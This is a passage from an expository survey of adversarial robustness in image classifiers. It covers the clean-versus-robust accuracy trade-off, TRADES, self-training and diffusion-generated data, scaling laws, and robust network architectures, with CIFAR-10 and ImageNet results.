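Dropout, which switches off randomly chosen units during training, is meant to improve generalisation. It raised the robust accuracy of one TRADES network on CIFAR-10 from 48.58% to 52.32%, with almost no change in clean accuracy. With plain adversarial training, it raised clean accuracy from 83.51% to 85.20% but lowered robust accuracy slightly, from 43.51% to 43.07%. An ordinary network with dropout had a much higher clean accuracy of 93.87%.

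### Too little data for robustness

In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) proved that robust learning can require many more examples than ordinary learning. They studied two classes with normally distributed features and opposite means. With a suitable level of noise, a single labelled example is enough for 99% clean accuracy. Robust accuracy requires a number of examples proportional to ε²√d, up to a logarithmic factor, where ε is the perturbation size and d is the number of features. This lower bound holds for every learning algorithm, whatever network it uses.

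Suppose there are 10,000 features, each with a mean of 1 in one class and −1 in the other, plus noise with a standard deviation of 5. The simplest learner takes one example, multiplies it by its label and uses the result as the weights of a linear classifier. Each weight is the correct value plus noise five times as large. On clean inputs, most of this noise cancels in the weighted sum, so the classifier is right more than 99.9% of the time, with a typical margin of 10,000.

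Under attack, the noise in the weights no longer cancels out. The worst-case margin formula for linear classifiers shows that an attacker gains from the absolute size of every weight, including the part that is noise. The absolute weights add up to about 40,700, so an attacker with a budget of 0.5 can reduce the margin by about 20,300, and robust accuracy is close to zero. Averaging 25 examples reduces the noise in each weight to a standard deviation of 1 and the sum of the absolute weights to about 11,700. The same attacker can then reduce the margin by only about 5,800, and robust accuracy is close to 100%.

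How much extra data robustness requires depends on the kind of data. Schmidt and colleagues also studied features that are always 1 or −1. Rounding each altered feature to the nearer of those two values undoes any change smaller than 1, so one training example is again enough. Adding a similar thresholding layer greatly reduced the number of pictures needed for robustness on MNIST, whose digits are nearly black and white, but made no significant difference on CIFAR-10. On SVHN, which has more than 600,000 training pictures including its extra set, clean accuracy levelled off with far fewer pictures than robust accuracy did.

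Robust accuracy can require more data than clean accuracy even when the classes are separated. *Sample Complexity of Adversarially Robust Linear Classification on Separated Data* (2020) considers distributions on which some linear classifier is perfectly accurate and robust. On these distributions, the number of examples needed for robust accuracy grows with the number of features, while the number needed for clean accuracy does not.

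### How correct examples can raise the error

A shortage of data explains low robust accuracy more directly than it explains a loss of clean accuracy. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues, 2020) showed that training on adversarial examples can reduce clean accuracy even though their labels are correct.

Their simplest case is a linear model with three inputs. Suppose the true weights are (1, 0, 2) and the training set contains only the input (0, 0, 1), with output 2. Many weight vectors fit this example, and the learner chooses the shortest, (0, 0, 2). We now add the input (1, 1, 0) with its correct output, 1. The first two weights must add up to 1, so the shortest solution is (0.5, 0.5, 2). This moves the first weight closer to its true value but the second further away.

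Whether this helps depends on how much each input varies. If the inputs are independent with mean zero and have variances of 1 and 5 respectively, the expected squared error rises from 1 to 0.25 + 5 × 0.25 = 1.5. The added example was correct, but the learner's bias towards short weight vectors spread its effect to the wrong input. Enough further examples would determine both weights and remove the harm.

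This explanation predicts that the loss of clean accuracy should shrink as the training set grows, and Raghunathan and colleagues observed this on CIFAR-10. Tsipras and colleagues instead found that adversarial training improved clean accuracy when training images were scarce, most clearly on MNIST, and reduced it when they were plentiful. The two findings may be compatible. Raghunathan and colleagues cite Min and colleagues (2020), who showed that in some simple models with a weak attacker, the accuracy loss first grows with more data and later shrinks to zero. With a strong attacker, it persists even with infinite data. Neither set of CIFAR-10 experiments has enough data to show which case applies to photographs.

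Raghunathan and colleagues tested a remedy called robust self-training. An ordinary network first labels a large collection of unlabelled pictures. A second network then trains on these and the original pictures, with both clean and adversarial versions. They proved that, for linear regression without noise and with unlimited unlabelled inputs, this never raises the ordinary error and makes the robust error equal to it. On CIFAR-10 they used 500,000 unlabelled pictures and a 20-step gradient attack at 8/255:

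| Training method | Unlabelled pictures | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | No | 95.2 | 0.8 |
| PGD | No | 87.3 | 45.8 |
| TRADES | No | 84.0 | 55.4 |
| Ordinary self-training | Yes | 96.4 | 0.3 |
| Robust self-training with PGD | Yes | 91.8 | 58.5 |
| Robust self-training with TRADES | Yes | 89.7 | 63.1 |

With PGD training, the loss of clean accuracy fell from 7.9 points to 4.6 when unlabelled images were added, comparing each robust network with an ordinary one trained on the same images. This is good evidence that much of the loss is avoidable. However, the result without unlabelled images exactly matches the 2017 figures of Mądry and colleagues, so it may have been taken from their paper, and some of the improvement may come from other differences in training. The result also doesn't show that more data would remove the remaining 4.6 points.

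The loss of accuracy also depends on which changes the attacker can make. When Raghunathan and colleagues trained against image rotations and shifts, using the worst of ten random transformations, clean accuracy rose from 94.6% to 95.0%. Robust self-training raised it to 95.8%. Robustness to changes of this kind evidently doesn't require a network to ignore useful evidence.

### Useful features that people cannot see

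Tsipras and colleagues assume in their toy distribution that some features are predictive but easy to reverse. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues tested whether photographs contain such features in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019). They define a feature as any function that turns a picture into a number. A feature is useful if this number correlates with the correct label, and robust if the correlation holds under the worst permitted change to the picture. A useful feature is non-robust if the correlation does not hold under that change.

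For their main experiment, they built a training set that looks mislabelled to a person. For example, they slightly altered a picture of a dog so that an ordinary network classified it as a cat, then saved the altered picture with the label "cat". After doing this for the whole training set, they trained a new network on the altered pictures and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled ones.

When they chose the new classes at random, the network classified 63.3% of the CIFAR-10 test pictures correctly, compared with 10% for guessing. The network could not have learned what a cat looks like from the visible dog, so the small changes must have carried information that also applies to real cats.

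The alterations may also have introduced faint traces of robust, visible cat features. Ilyas and colleagues cite an analysis by Goh showing that these traces account for a small amount of accuracy. A second version of the experiment guards against this by relabelling each class as a fixed other class, so that every dog is labelled a cat. A network that learned the visible features would then call real dogs cats and score close to zero on the test, but accuracy was still 43.7%.

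This supports Tsipras and colleagues' premise that ordinary networks use predictive features which an attacker can reverse, but not their premise that robust features are insufficient without them. Ilyas and colleagues describe a distribution in which ordinary training learns an accurate but fragile classifier, although a perfectly accurate and robust one exists and robust training finds it. They also note that Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples that do not exploit useful features, so non-robust features are not the only source of vulnerability. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether non-robust features, which Ilyas and colleagues extracted from networks trained with labels, are useful in general.

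### Superposition

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, attribute adversarial examples to how networks store features. A layer with n units has n independent directions, but it can represent more than n features if their directions overlap, which is called superposition. This works well when few features are active at once, because interference is then low.

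An attacker can deliberately make the interference build up. Suppose 50 features each overlap with a target feature by 0.1. Activating one of them by 0.1 adds 0.01 to the target, but activating all 50 by that much adds 0.5. On this account, robustness requires less overlap and therefore fewer stored features, which would lower clean accuracy.

Gorton and Lewis tested the idea on small networks that compress 100 features into 20 units and then reconstruct them. They controlled superposition by changing how often each feature was zero, because a network stores more features when each one appears less often. Vulnerability generally rose with superposition, apart from a dip where features formed opposite pairs. The effect also ran in the other direction, since adversarial training reduced superposition.

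The evidence from realistic networks is less direct because nobody can set or measure their superposition. Gorton and Lewis used sparse autoencoders, which try to rebuild a layer's activity from a small number of features. The autoencoders rebuilt the activity of adversarially trained ResNet-18s more accurately than that of an ordinary one, as expected if robust networks have less superposition. In the last stage of the network, PGD examples also activated 351 features on average, compared with 126 for clean pictures. Gorton and Lewis say they have no alternative explanation for the improvement, but they have not ruled one out. Robust training might, for example, make the activity easier to rebuild by making it vary in simpler ways.

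They conclude that a trade-off is unavoidable only if superposition is a primary cause of adversarial examples, which they have not shown. Even then, the loss of accuracy would come from the network's limited size. It should shrink as networks grow, because a network with more units could store the same features with less overlap. Network size makes no difference, by contrast, in the distribution of Tsipras and colleagues.

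### Whether the definition creates the conflict

Pang, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition*, argue that the standard objective rewards the wrong behaviour. Suppose an unaltered picture has a 90% probability of being a cat, and a permitted change lowers the true probability to 60%. An ideal model would answer 90% for the first picture and 60% for the second. The standard objective trains the model to answer 90% for both, so it penalises the correct answer for the second picture.

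The penalty can be calculated with KL divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another and is zero when they match. Comparing the required 90% with the model's 60% gives 0.9 ln(0.9/0.6) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.4), or about 0.23. SCORE, an alternative from Pang and colleagues, compares the model's answer on the altered picture with the true probabilities for that picture, so the penalty is zero. The ideal model therefore has the lowest possible loss under both the ordinary objective and SCORE.

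SCORE is hard to use because nobody knows the true probabilities for an altered photograph. Pang and colleagues proved that the standard objective can serve as an approximate substitute if a suitable measure of distance replaces KL divergence. In practice they used squared error. With PGD training and a cap on the loss, this raised a ResNet-18's clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 82.46% to 82.80% and its accuracy under AutoAttack from 48.39% to 49.63%. With TRADES, clean accuracy rose from 81.47% to 83.75% and robust accuracy from 49.14% to 49.57%.

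These gains are small compared with the total loss of clean accuracy, and the new definition may not have caused them. PGD training with squared error still compares the altered picture with its original label. Squared error also puts less emphasis than KL divergence on pictures the network gets badly wrong, which could help for reasons unrelated to the definition. Pang and colleagues accept that some conflict remains when training data are limited.

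Their redefinition lets the probabilities change within the budget but assumes that the most likely class stays the same. That assumption fails in the toy distribution of Tsipras and colleagues. After the attack, the odds for a typical example whose strong feature still agrees with its original label are more than a million to one in favour of the opposite class. Robust accuracy counts "opposite class" as a mistake, although it is the best answer given the altered features. If we instead scored answers against the most likely class of the altered input, the best ordinary classifier would make no mistakes and the conflict would disappear.

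The assumption is more plausible for photographs, because researchers choose perturbation budgets that should be too small to change the true class. Any exceptions would limit robust accuracy under the standard definition.

*Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors* (2024) separates three meanings of robustness. The strictest requires a correct answer for every nearby input, judged by that input's own true class. A weaker one requires a correct answer for the original input and the same answer for every nearby input. The weakest requires only that all these answers match, so a classifier that labels everything "cat" satisfies it perfectly. The paper argues that certified accuracy is limited by the Bayes error, the error rate that even the best possible classifier has because the classes overlap. How much this limits image classifiers depends on how much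 their classes overlap, which researchers cannot measure directly from a finite dataset.

### Proved, measured and conjectured

| Claim | Proved | Measured | Still conjectured |
|---|---|---|---|
| High clean accuracy rules out high robust accuracy | For the toy distribution of Tsipras and colleagues | Current robust networks lose clean accuracy | That photographs impose the same limit |
| An accurate and robust classifier exists | If the complete classes are far enough apart | Four image datasets are separated | That the underlying classes are separated too |
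| Robust learning needs more data | For normally distributed features | Clean accuracy levels off earlier on SVHN | That more data would remove the whole loss |
| Correct extra examples can raise the error | For linear regression | The loss on CIFAR-10 shrinks with more data | That the same mechanism acts in deep networks |
| Networks use fragile but predictive features | For simple distributions | Networks learn from pictures with seemingly wrong labels | That high accuracy requires these features |
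| Superposition causes vulnerability | No proof | Changing it alters robustness in small networks | That it is the main cause in large ones |
| The definition of robustness causes the loss | The standard objective can penalise the ideal model | Squared error brings small gains | That the definition explains most of the loss |

Nobody has proved that robust training must lower clean accuracy on photographs, or trained a network that avoids the drop at a perturbation limit of 8/255. The self-training results suggest that a shortage of data explains much of the drop, since adding images improved both clean and robust accuracy.

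## What changed objectives, extra data and larger models gain

Even if adversarial training has to cost some clean accuracy, an engineer can choose how much to give up. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, turned this choice into a number in the loss. Their method, TRADES, starts by splitting robust error, the share of pictures that an attacker can get misclassified, into two parts:

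robust error = natural error + boundary error

Natural error is the share of pictures that the network gets wrong without any attack. Boundary error is the share that it gets right but that a permitted change can push across its decision boundary, where the answer changes. A network with 90% clean accuracy and 50% robust accuracy has a natural error of 10% and a boundary error of 40%.

### The TRADES loss and its weight β

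The standard min-max objective compares the network's answer on the altered picture with the correct label. This lowers both kinds of error, but the engineer cannot give one more weight than the other. TRADES has a separate term for each:

min over θ of E [ L(f(x), y) + β · max over x′ of KL( f(x) ‖ f(x′) ) ]

Here f(x) is the network's list of class probabilities for the clean picture, and f(x′) is its list for an altered picture within the budget. The cross-entropy L stands in for natural error, and the KL divergence stands in for boundary error because it is large when a permitted change shifts the probabilities a lot. The weight β, which Zhang and colleagues write as 1/λ, sets the balance between the two.

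Suppose network A gives the correct one of two classes a probability of 90% on the clean picture and 60% after the worst change, while network B gives it 60% on both. The cross-entropy on the clean picture is 0.11 for A and 0.51 for B, and the KL divergence is 0.23 for A and zero for B. The TRADES loss is 0.11 + 0.23β for A and 0.51 for B, so training favours A when β is below about 1.8 and B when it is higher. Standard adversarial training uses only the altered picture, so it gives both networks the same loss, 0.51.

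In TRADES, Zhang and colleagues add a little random noise to the clean picture before the first step of the attack. Without the noise, the KL divergence would start at zero, its lowest possible value, so its gradient would also be zero and PGD would never leave the starting point.

"Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy", which introduced TRADES, illustrates the two extremes of this trade-off with inputs on a line from 0 to 1, where the correct class alternates in stripes of width ε. A classifier that follows the stripes has no natural error, but an attacker can always reach the next stripe, so its robust error is 100%. A classifier that gives the same answer everywhere has 50% error with or without an attack. TRADES tends towards the first classifier as β approaches zero and towards the second as β grows without limit.

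Zhang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with different weights and tested it with 20-step PGD at a budget of 0.031:

| β | Clean accuracy (%) | Accuracy under PGD (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.31 | 26.53 |
| 0.2 | 89.56 | 37.71 |
| 0.4 | 87.91 | 41.50 |
| 1 | 87.01 | 44.68 |
| 2 | 85.22 | 48.22 |
| 3 | 83.82 | 49.67 |
| 5 | 81.72 | 50.64 |

Raising β from 0.1 to 0.2 adds 6.4 points of robust accuracy for each point of clean accuracy lost, but raising it from 3 to 5 adds less than half a point for each point lost. On MNIST, clean accuracy falls by only 0.25 points over the same range of β.

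In these experiments, a wide network trained using TRADES with β = 1 had higher clean accuracy (88.64% against 87.30%) and higher accuracy under PGD (49.14% against 47.04%) than the network of Mądry and colleagues. Raising β to 6 increased accuracy under PGD to 56.61% but lowered clean accuracy to 84.92%. Part of TRADES's advantage came from overfitting in the baseline, which Rice and colleagues identified.

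A more recent comparison supports this. In *Robust Alignment*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) trained a ResNet-18 with TRADES and with PGD training, kept the best checkpoint of each run and averaged three runs. TRADES had 47.62% accuracy under AutoAttack and 79.67% clean accuracy, compared with 46.74% and 82.92% for PGD training. TRADES therefore raised robust accuracy by less than one point and lowered clean accuracy by more than three.

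### Recent methods that claim a better balance

Wang, Ye and colleagues based their method, RAAT, on an observation about training pictures near the decision boundary. The network classified these pictures correctly, but an attack with a tenth of the budget could change its answer. Weakening or removing the training attack on these pictures hardly changed the network's robustness, whereas weakening it on all the other pictures seriously reduced robustness. The researchers conclude that full-strength attacks on the boundary pictures mostly complicate the decision boundary, which lowers clean accuracy without adding robustness.

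RAAT therefore uses a smaller, fixed perturbation for boundary pictures. It also makes two differently cropped or flipped versions of each picture, attacks both and blends the results. An added loss term trains the network's output on the blend to match its outputs on the two unattacked versions, blended in the same proportions. This is meant to make the network's probabilities shift gradually as a picture changes, as long as the most likely class stays the same.

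*Generalist++* (Wang, Mo and colleagues, 2025) trains two copies of one network, one on clean pictures and the other on adversarial ones, each with its own settings. A third set of parameters is a running average of a weighted blend of the two copies. From a certain point in training, both copies are periodically reset to that average. The resets keep the copies from drifting far apart, since averaging the parameters of two very different networks usually produces a bad network. The method avoids the conflict between the clean and adversarial objectives inside one loss, but it still requires choosing a blending weight, which plays much the same role as β.

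A third approach restricts which parameters adversarial training may change. In *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training*, Wang, Ding and Wang (2026) started with a ViT-B vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet and recorded the size of each parameter's gradient during adversarial training on CIFAR-10. The 5% of parameters with the largest gradients accounted for 67.7% of the total gradient size. Their method, SAFT, updates only the parameters with the largest gradients, about 3.1 million of 85.2 million, and freezes the rest.

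The following CIFAR-10 results compare RAAT and SAFT with the baselines in the same papers, at a budget of 8/255. Each cell gives clean accuracy and then accuracy under AutoAttack:

| Method | Network | Baseline (%) | New method (%) | Do both rise? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAAT | ResNet-18 | PGD: 82.92 / 46.74 | 83.69 / 47.94 | Yes |
| RAAT | WideResNet-28-10 | PGD: 87.49 / 50.96 | 87.54 / 51.76 | Yes, clean by 0.05 |
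| RAAT with weight averaging | PreActResNet-18 | PGD with weight averaging: 83.50 / 49.89 | 82.76 / 51.65 | No, clean falls |
| SAFT with PGD | ViT-B | All parameters: 85.04 / 41.16 | 82.55 / 41.61 | No, clean falls |
| SAFT with TRADES | ViT-B | All parameters: 86.24 / 41.38 | 87.00 / 41.04 | No, robust falls |

RAAT used no extra images, whereas SAFT used ImageNet pre-training. On the ResNet-18, RAAT improves on PGD training by more than the variation between runs. Cons-AT, an earlier method, trains a network to give similar answers to two attacked versions of an image. RAAT beats it by only 0.27 points in clean accuracy and 0.22 in robust accuracy, which is about the size of the variation between runs. When both RAAT and PGD training use weight averaging, RAAT gives up some clean accuracy for robustness, as TRADES does.

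SAFT is better understood as a way to save memory. With ViT-B, it beats LoRA, which trains small added matrices instead of the original weights, by about three points on both clean and robust accuracy. On two other transformers, however, it scores lower on both than training every parameter. Wang, Ding and Wang acknowledge that it does not eliminate the trade-off between the two. SAFT also takes as long to run as full adversarial training, because it still computes every gradient.

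### Unlabelled pictures

Gains of around one point are small beside those from extra data. Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, took 500,000 unlabelled pictures from 80 Million Tiny Images, the collection from which CIFAR-10 was originally selected. They then applied robust self-training with the TRADES loss, using labels guessed by an ordinary network. Clean accuracy rose from 84.9% to 89.7%, and accuracy under the strongest of several PGD-type attacks rose from 55.4% to 62.5%. (The self-training figures that Raghunathan and colleagues reported for TRADES match this network under a slightly weaker attack.)

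The ordinary network gets some of the labels wrong, but this need not do much harm. In the model of Schmidt and colleagues, a simple learner multiplies each example by its label and averages the results. If the class means are μ and −μ and two-thirds of the guessed labels are right, the average is roughly (2/3 − 1/3)μ, or μ/3, plus noise that shrinks as the number of examples grows. This average is shorter than μ but points in nearly the same direction, and a linear classifier's answers depend only on the direction. Carmon and colleagues proved that, in this model, the extra examples that robust learning needs can all be unlabelled.

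Irrelevant pictures do more damage. If half the unlabelled examples belong to neither class, their bound requires twice as many relevant examples, and so four times as many examples in total. They therefore used a classifier to pick suitable pictures from the collection.

Carmon and colleagues removed the labels from SVHN's 531,000 extra training pictures, and training on them still raised robust accuracy by 4 to 10 points. Restoring the correct labels added at most one more point, so most of the gain came from the pictures themselves.

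### Pictures made by diffusion models

Suitable extra pictures are not always available, so researchers tried generating them with diffusion models. A diffusion model is a network trained to remove noise from pictures. It makes a new picture by starting with pure noise and removing the noise in steps.

*Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness* (2021) compares images from three kinds of generative model and finds that only those from DDPM, an early diffusion model, prevented robust overfitting when the classifier trained without weight averaging. *Improving Robustness using Generated Data* (2021) reports that DDPM images raised the best robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 without outside data from 57.14% to 66.10%, compared with 65.87% for the best network trained with outside images.

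This is surprising because the generator learned only from the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images and so had no outside information. A plausible reason is that the classifier must learn stable answers at many different points, and a good generator provides new points that still look like members of their class.

Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, replaced DDPM with a newer diffusion model, EDM. EDM has a lower FID, a score that measures how far the statistics of generated pictures are from those of real ones, with zero as a perfect match. All the networks below are WideResNet-70-16s, and an epoch means 50,000 training pictures, whether real or generated:

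| Generated pictures | Epochs | Clean accuracy (%) | Accuracy under AutoAttack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | 85.29 | 57.14 |
| 1 million from DDPM | 800 | 88.54 | 64.20 |
| 100 million from DDPM | 2,000 | 88.74 | 66.11 |
| 1 million from EDM | 400 | 91.98 | 65.54 |
| 5 million from EDM | 800 | 92.58 | 67.92 |
| 50 million from EDM | 2,000 | 93.25 | 70.69 |

With each generator, both accuracies rise with every increase in the number of pictures, but the networks given more pictures also trained for longer, so the table does not isolate the effect of quantity. The two 2,000-epoch runs allow a better comparison of the generators. Both accuracies were about 4.5 points higher with EDM than with DDPM, using half as many pictures. Better images may not explain all of this gain, because Wang, Pang and colleagues specified the class of each EDM picture, whereas the labels for the DDPM pictures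 had to be guessed.

The generator's own training data can matter even more. On TinyImageNet, which has 200 of the ImageNet classes, an EDM trained only on TinyImageNet raised clean accuracy by 2.06 points to 53.62% and robust accuracy by 1.84 points to 23.40%. An EDM trained on all of ImageNet raised them to 65.19% and 31.30%. Most of that improvement probably comes from the ImageNet pictures outside TinyImageNet, which influenced the classifier through the generated images.

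Diffusion models may also help without generating images. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) finds that their internal representations of images are diverse and partly robust. Training a classifier to align its representations with those of a diffusion model improved adversarial training consistently across the settings and datasets tested.

### A scaling law for adversarial training

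The network trained with 50 million EDM pictures still failed on almost 30% of the test pictures under attack. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) studied how much further scaling would help. They trained eight sizes of WideResNet, from 6 million to 316 million parameters, on between 5 million and 100 million generated pictures. The pictures had seven levels of quality, with FIDs from 35.54 (worst) to 1.65 (best), and the lower levels came largely from stopping EDM after fewer steps. They trained every network with the TRADES loss at β = 5 and, with rare exceptions, used each picture only once per network, so a larger dataset meant new pictures.

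They then fitted a formula for the loss under attack:

loss = 6.69 / N^0.24 + B / D^0.23 + E

N is the number of parameters and D the number of training pictures. The first term is the loss that a larger network would remove, and the second is the loss that more pictures would remove. E is what remains however large both become. Picture quality enters through B and E:

B = 9.89 × (1 + FID)^−0.28 and E = 0.48 × (1 + FID)^0.16

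Worse pictures raise E, which lowers the best result that any amount of scaling can reach. They also lower B, so extra pictures have less loss to remove. A straight line converts the loss into accuracy under a 40-step PGD attack:

accuracy = 1.2575 − 0.7496 × loss

For a network with 366 million parameters and 500 million training pictures at an FID of 1.65, the three terms are about 0.06, 0.08 and 0.56, giving a loss of 0.70 and a predicted accuracy of about 74%. Bartoldson and colleagues trained a network of this size, a WideResNet-94-16, which reached 73.71% accuracy under AutoAttack and 93.68% on clean pictures. Its robust accuracy was three points above the previous result from Wang, Pang and colleagues. Accuracy under AutoAttack is usually about one point lower than under this PGD attack, so the network did slightly better than predicted, perhaps because one in eight of its training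 pictures was real.

The formula also indicates how to divide a fixed amount of computation between the size of the network and the number of pictures. Both should grow at about the same rate when the pictures are good, but with the worst pictures most of the extra computation should go to the network. By this standard, the WideResNet-70-16 of Wang, Pang and colleagues, with 267 million parameters, was too large for its training run. Bartoldson and colleagues used the same computation to train a network of 79 million parameters on more pictures. It reached 71.59% under AutoAttack, 0.9 points higher than the larger network, with almost the same clean accuracy. Another of their networks, trained only on generated pictures, reached 71.7%.

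Further scaling would yield little, since the fitted exponents imply that ten times the computation would add about 2.4 percentage points to the accuracy of Bartoldson and colleagues' best network. With unlimited computation and images of the best available quality, the loss would fall to 0.56, which corresponds to 84% accuracy. With perfect images, it would fall to 0.48, or 90% accuracy. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that reaching human-level accuracy would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading chips of 2024, even with unlimited perfect data.

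These limits are much less certain than the predictions for networks small enough to train. Their best network took a little over 10²¹ operations, so the estimate for human level extends the curve by almost nine orders of magnitude. No network in the study had a loss close to 0.48, and the straight line relating loss to accuracy may bend before that point. A second formula they fitted to the same kind of data puts the remaining loss at 0.52, which would lower the limit from 90% to about 87%. The constants also come from only one family of networks and one training method. A better method could have a lower E, so the plateau is a forecast only for current practice.

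### Pictures that fool people too

Bartoldson and colleagues also investigated why accuracy might level off below 100%. Their best network misclassified 2,629 of the 10,000 test pictures under AutoAttack. They showed these altered pictures to three people and GPT-4, a general-purpose AI model that accepts images. Each judge chose one of the ten classes and rated their confidence as low or high. The people later classified the unaltered versions too.

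A picture counted as valid if at least two of the four judges chose the original label, or if one chose it with high confidence. The other 727 were invalid, meaning they no longer clearly showed the labelled object. In 39% of these, most of the judges gave the same wrong answer as the network. One horse, for example, had come to look like a dog. The rest were ambiguous, with no recognisable object.

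On average, the three people were right on about 64% of the 2,629 pictures. If they were also right on all 7,371 pictures that the network classified correctly, their accuracy on the whole altered test set would be 90.46%. This is close to the 90% plateau in the scaling law, and Bartoldson and colleagues treat the agreement as support for both estimates.

The study is too small to be strong evidence. All three judges belonged to the research team, so they knew the dataset and could have guessed which result would support the argument. Nobody tested them on the other 7,371 pictures. Their accuracy was about 25 points higher on the unaltered versions, but they still got roughly 11% of those wrong. About 300 of the 950 or so errors that an average judge made on the altered pictures would therefore have happened without the attack. However, the attack was aimed at the network, not at the judges,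 so 90.46% does not measure how well people would resist an attack designed for them.

Even a modest number of invalid pictures undermines the benchmark's assumption that no change within the budget alters a picture's true class. If an attack turns a horse into something people call a dog, a network that answers "dog" is arguably right, but the benchmark counts it as wrong. To score 100%, a network would then have to give answers that people would reject.

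Bartoldson and colleagues propose excluding the invalid pictures. This raises their network's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49%, and the human estimate from 90.46% to 96.46%. The network's corrected figure is biased upwards, because they looked for invalid pictures only among those it got wrong. The correction would also be hard to apply to other networks. AutoAttack computes different changes for each network, so a picture that becomes invalid in an attack on one may stay recognisable in an attack on another. A fair benchmark would need an attack that preserves the true class, and nobody has a reliable automatic test for that.

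The same problem may affect training. In an example from Bartoldson and colleagues, a ten-step PGD attack, the kind used in training, made a picture of a horse look like a mixture of a horse and a dog. Training on such a picture with the label "horse" penalises the network for a reasonable answer. How often this happens is unknown.

### Later results and the predicted curve

Adding MeanSparse to the WideResNet-94-16 of Bartoldson and colleagues brought no real advance on CIFAR-10, because the gain in its score disappeared under an adaptive attack. The vision transformer of Wu, Song and colleagues is a stronger candidate for the record, with 74.97% accuracy under AutoAttack compared with 73.71% for the WideResNet without MeanSparse.

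That network's lead of 1.26 points in robust accuracy is consistent with the slow growth the scaling law predicts, since a WideResNet would need about three times as much computation to gain as much. The comparison is not a proper test of the law, because the constants may be different for transformers. The law predicts only performance under attack, so it does not cover the gain of about two points in clean accuracy.

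Nobody has fitted a comparable curve for ImageNet. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* claims a gain of 11.4 points, far larger than any recent step on CIFAR-10. Earlier robust training on ImageNet used much less data relative to the task's difficulty, so it may still be on the steep part of its curve.

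## Architectural defences

The scaling law for adversarial training describes WideResNets, a 2016 design that was not developed for adversarial robustness. Researchers have tried to improve on this design in three ways, all called architectural defences. Some look for networks that gain more from adversarial training. Others build networks whose output provably cannot change by more than a known amount for a given change in the input. A third group adds components intended to make a network robust with little or no adversarial training, but several of these have failed under stronger attacks.

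### Networks that respond well to adversarial training

A residual network consists of blocks, each of which computes a correction and adds it to the block's input. The network's depth is its number of blocks, and its width depends on how many channels, or feature maps, each layer computes. In *Revisiting Residual Networks for Adversarial Robustness*, Huang, Lu and colleagues (2023) adversarially trained more than 1,200 residual networks to find out which of these choices affect robustness.

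WideResNets use a basic block, in which two convolutions process all the channels together. A bottleneck block reduces the number of channels, runs its main convolution, and then increases the number again. Huang and colleagues split the main convolution into parallel groups and fed the results of earlier groups into later ones. They also added a form of squeeze-and-excitation (SE), a small side network that computes a weight for each channel from the channels' average values and multiplies the channel by that weight.

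The table gives their CIFAR-10 results at a budget of 8/255 for networks the size of a WideResNet-70-16. From the third row on, each row keeps the changes from the row above. C&W is a 40-step attack that uses differences between the network's scores instead of cross-entropy.

| Block design | Clean accuracy (%) | Accuracy under 20-step PGD (%) | Accuracy under C&W (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic block | 85.51 | 56.78 | 54.52 |
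| Bottleneck block | 85.47 | 57.49 | 55.07 |
| With parallel groups | 85.47 | 57.50 | 55.53 |
| With groups that build on one another | 86.29 | 59.48 | 56.94 |
| With modified SE | 86.55 | 60.48 | 57.78 |

All five networks have between 262 and 270 million parameters and need about the same computation, so size does not explain the gain of more than three points in robust accuracy. Clean accuracy also rose by a point. However, the best block depends on network size, since the basic block did better than the bottleneck in small networks.

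Huang and colleagues also report that, for a fixed amount of computation, deep and narrow networks are more robust than shallow and wide ones. They found the best depth-to-width ratio to be 7:3, counting depth in blocks per stage and width as a multiple of a small standard width. An ordinary WideResNet-70-16 has a ratio of 11:16. Their largest design, which combines the new block with the new proportions, reached 61.10% accuracy under AutoAttack without extra data, compared with 60.07% for the previous best network. It has 147 million parameters, and the earlier one has 267 million.

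They conclude that architecture can matter as much as the choice of training method, but their own chart of past records suggests it plays a smaller role at the top of the leaderboard. Better training and larger networks had already raised the record for models trained without extra data from 44.04% to 60.07%, and the redesign added one more point. The redesign's clearer benefit is that it reaches that level with little more than half the parameters.

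### How much a redesign adds to a well-trained network

In *Robust Architectural Design Principles*, Peng and colleagues (2023) extended this work to ImageNet. They started with a ResNet-50, trained it with a fast single-step method and changed one component at a time. The original network kept 30.59% accuracy under ten-step PGD at 4/255. Delaying the first reduction in image resolution added 2.5 percentage points, squeeze-and-excitation (SE) added 2.1, and replacing ReLU with SiLU, a smooth activation function, added 3.5.

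With all the changes, including new proportions of depth and width, the network reached 39.65% accuracy under the same attack. An ordinary ResNet-50 of the same size scored 30.43%, and an ordinary network with nearly five times as many parameters scored 36.23%. Clean accuracy also rose, from 56.09% to 62.02%.

On CIFAR-10 the gains were smaller, and they depended on how the network was trained:

| Network | Training | Ordinary design under AutoAttack (%) | Redesigned (%) | Gain (points) |
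|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-28-10 | PGD | 48.45 | 51.96 | 3.51 |
| WideResNet-28-10 | TRADES | 51.79 | 52.10 | 0.31 |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 1 million generated pictures | 61.66 | 65.11 | 3.45 |
| WideResNet-70-16 | PGD | 50.19 | 52.13 | 1.94 |
| WideResNet-70-16 | 1 million generated pictures | 65.02 | 66.33 | 1.31 |
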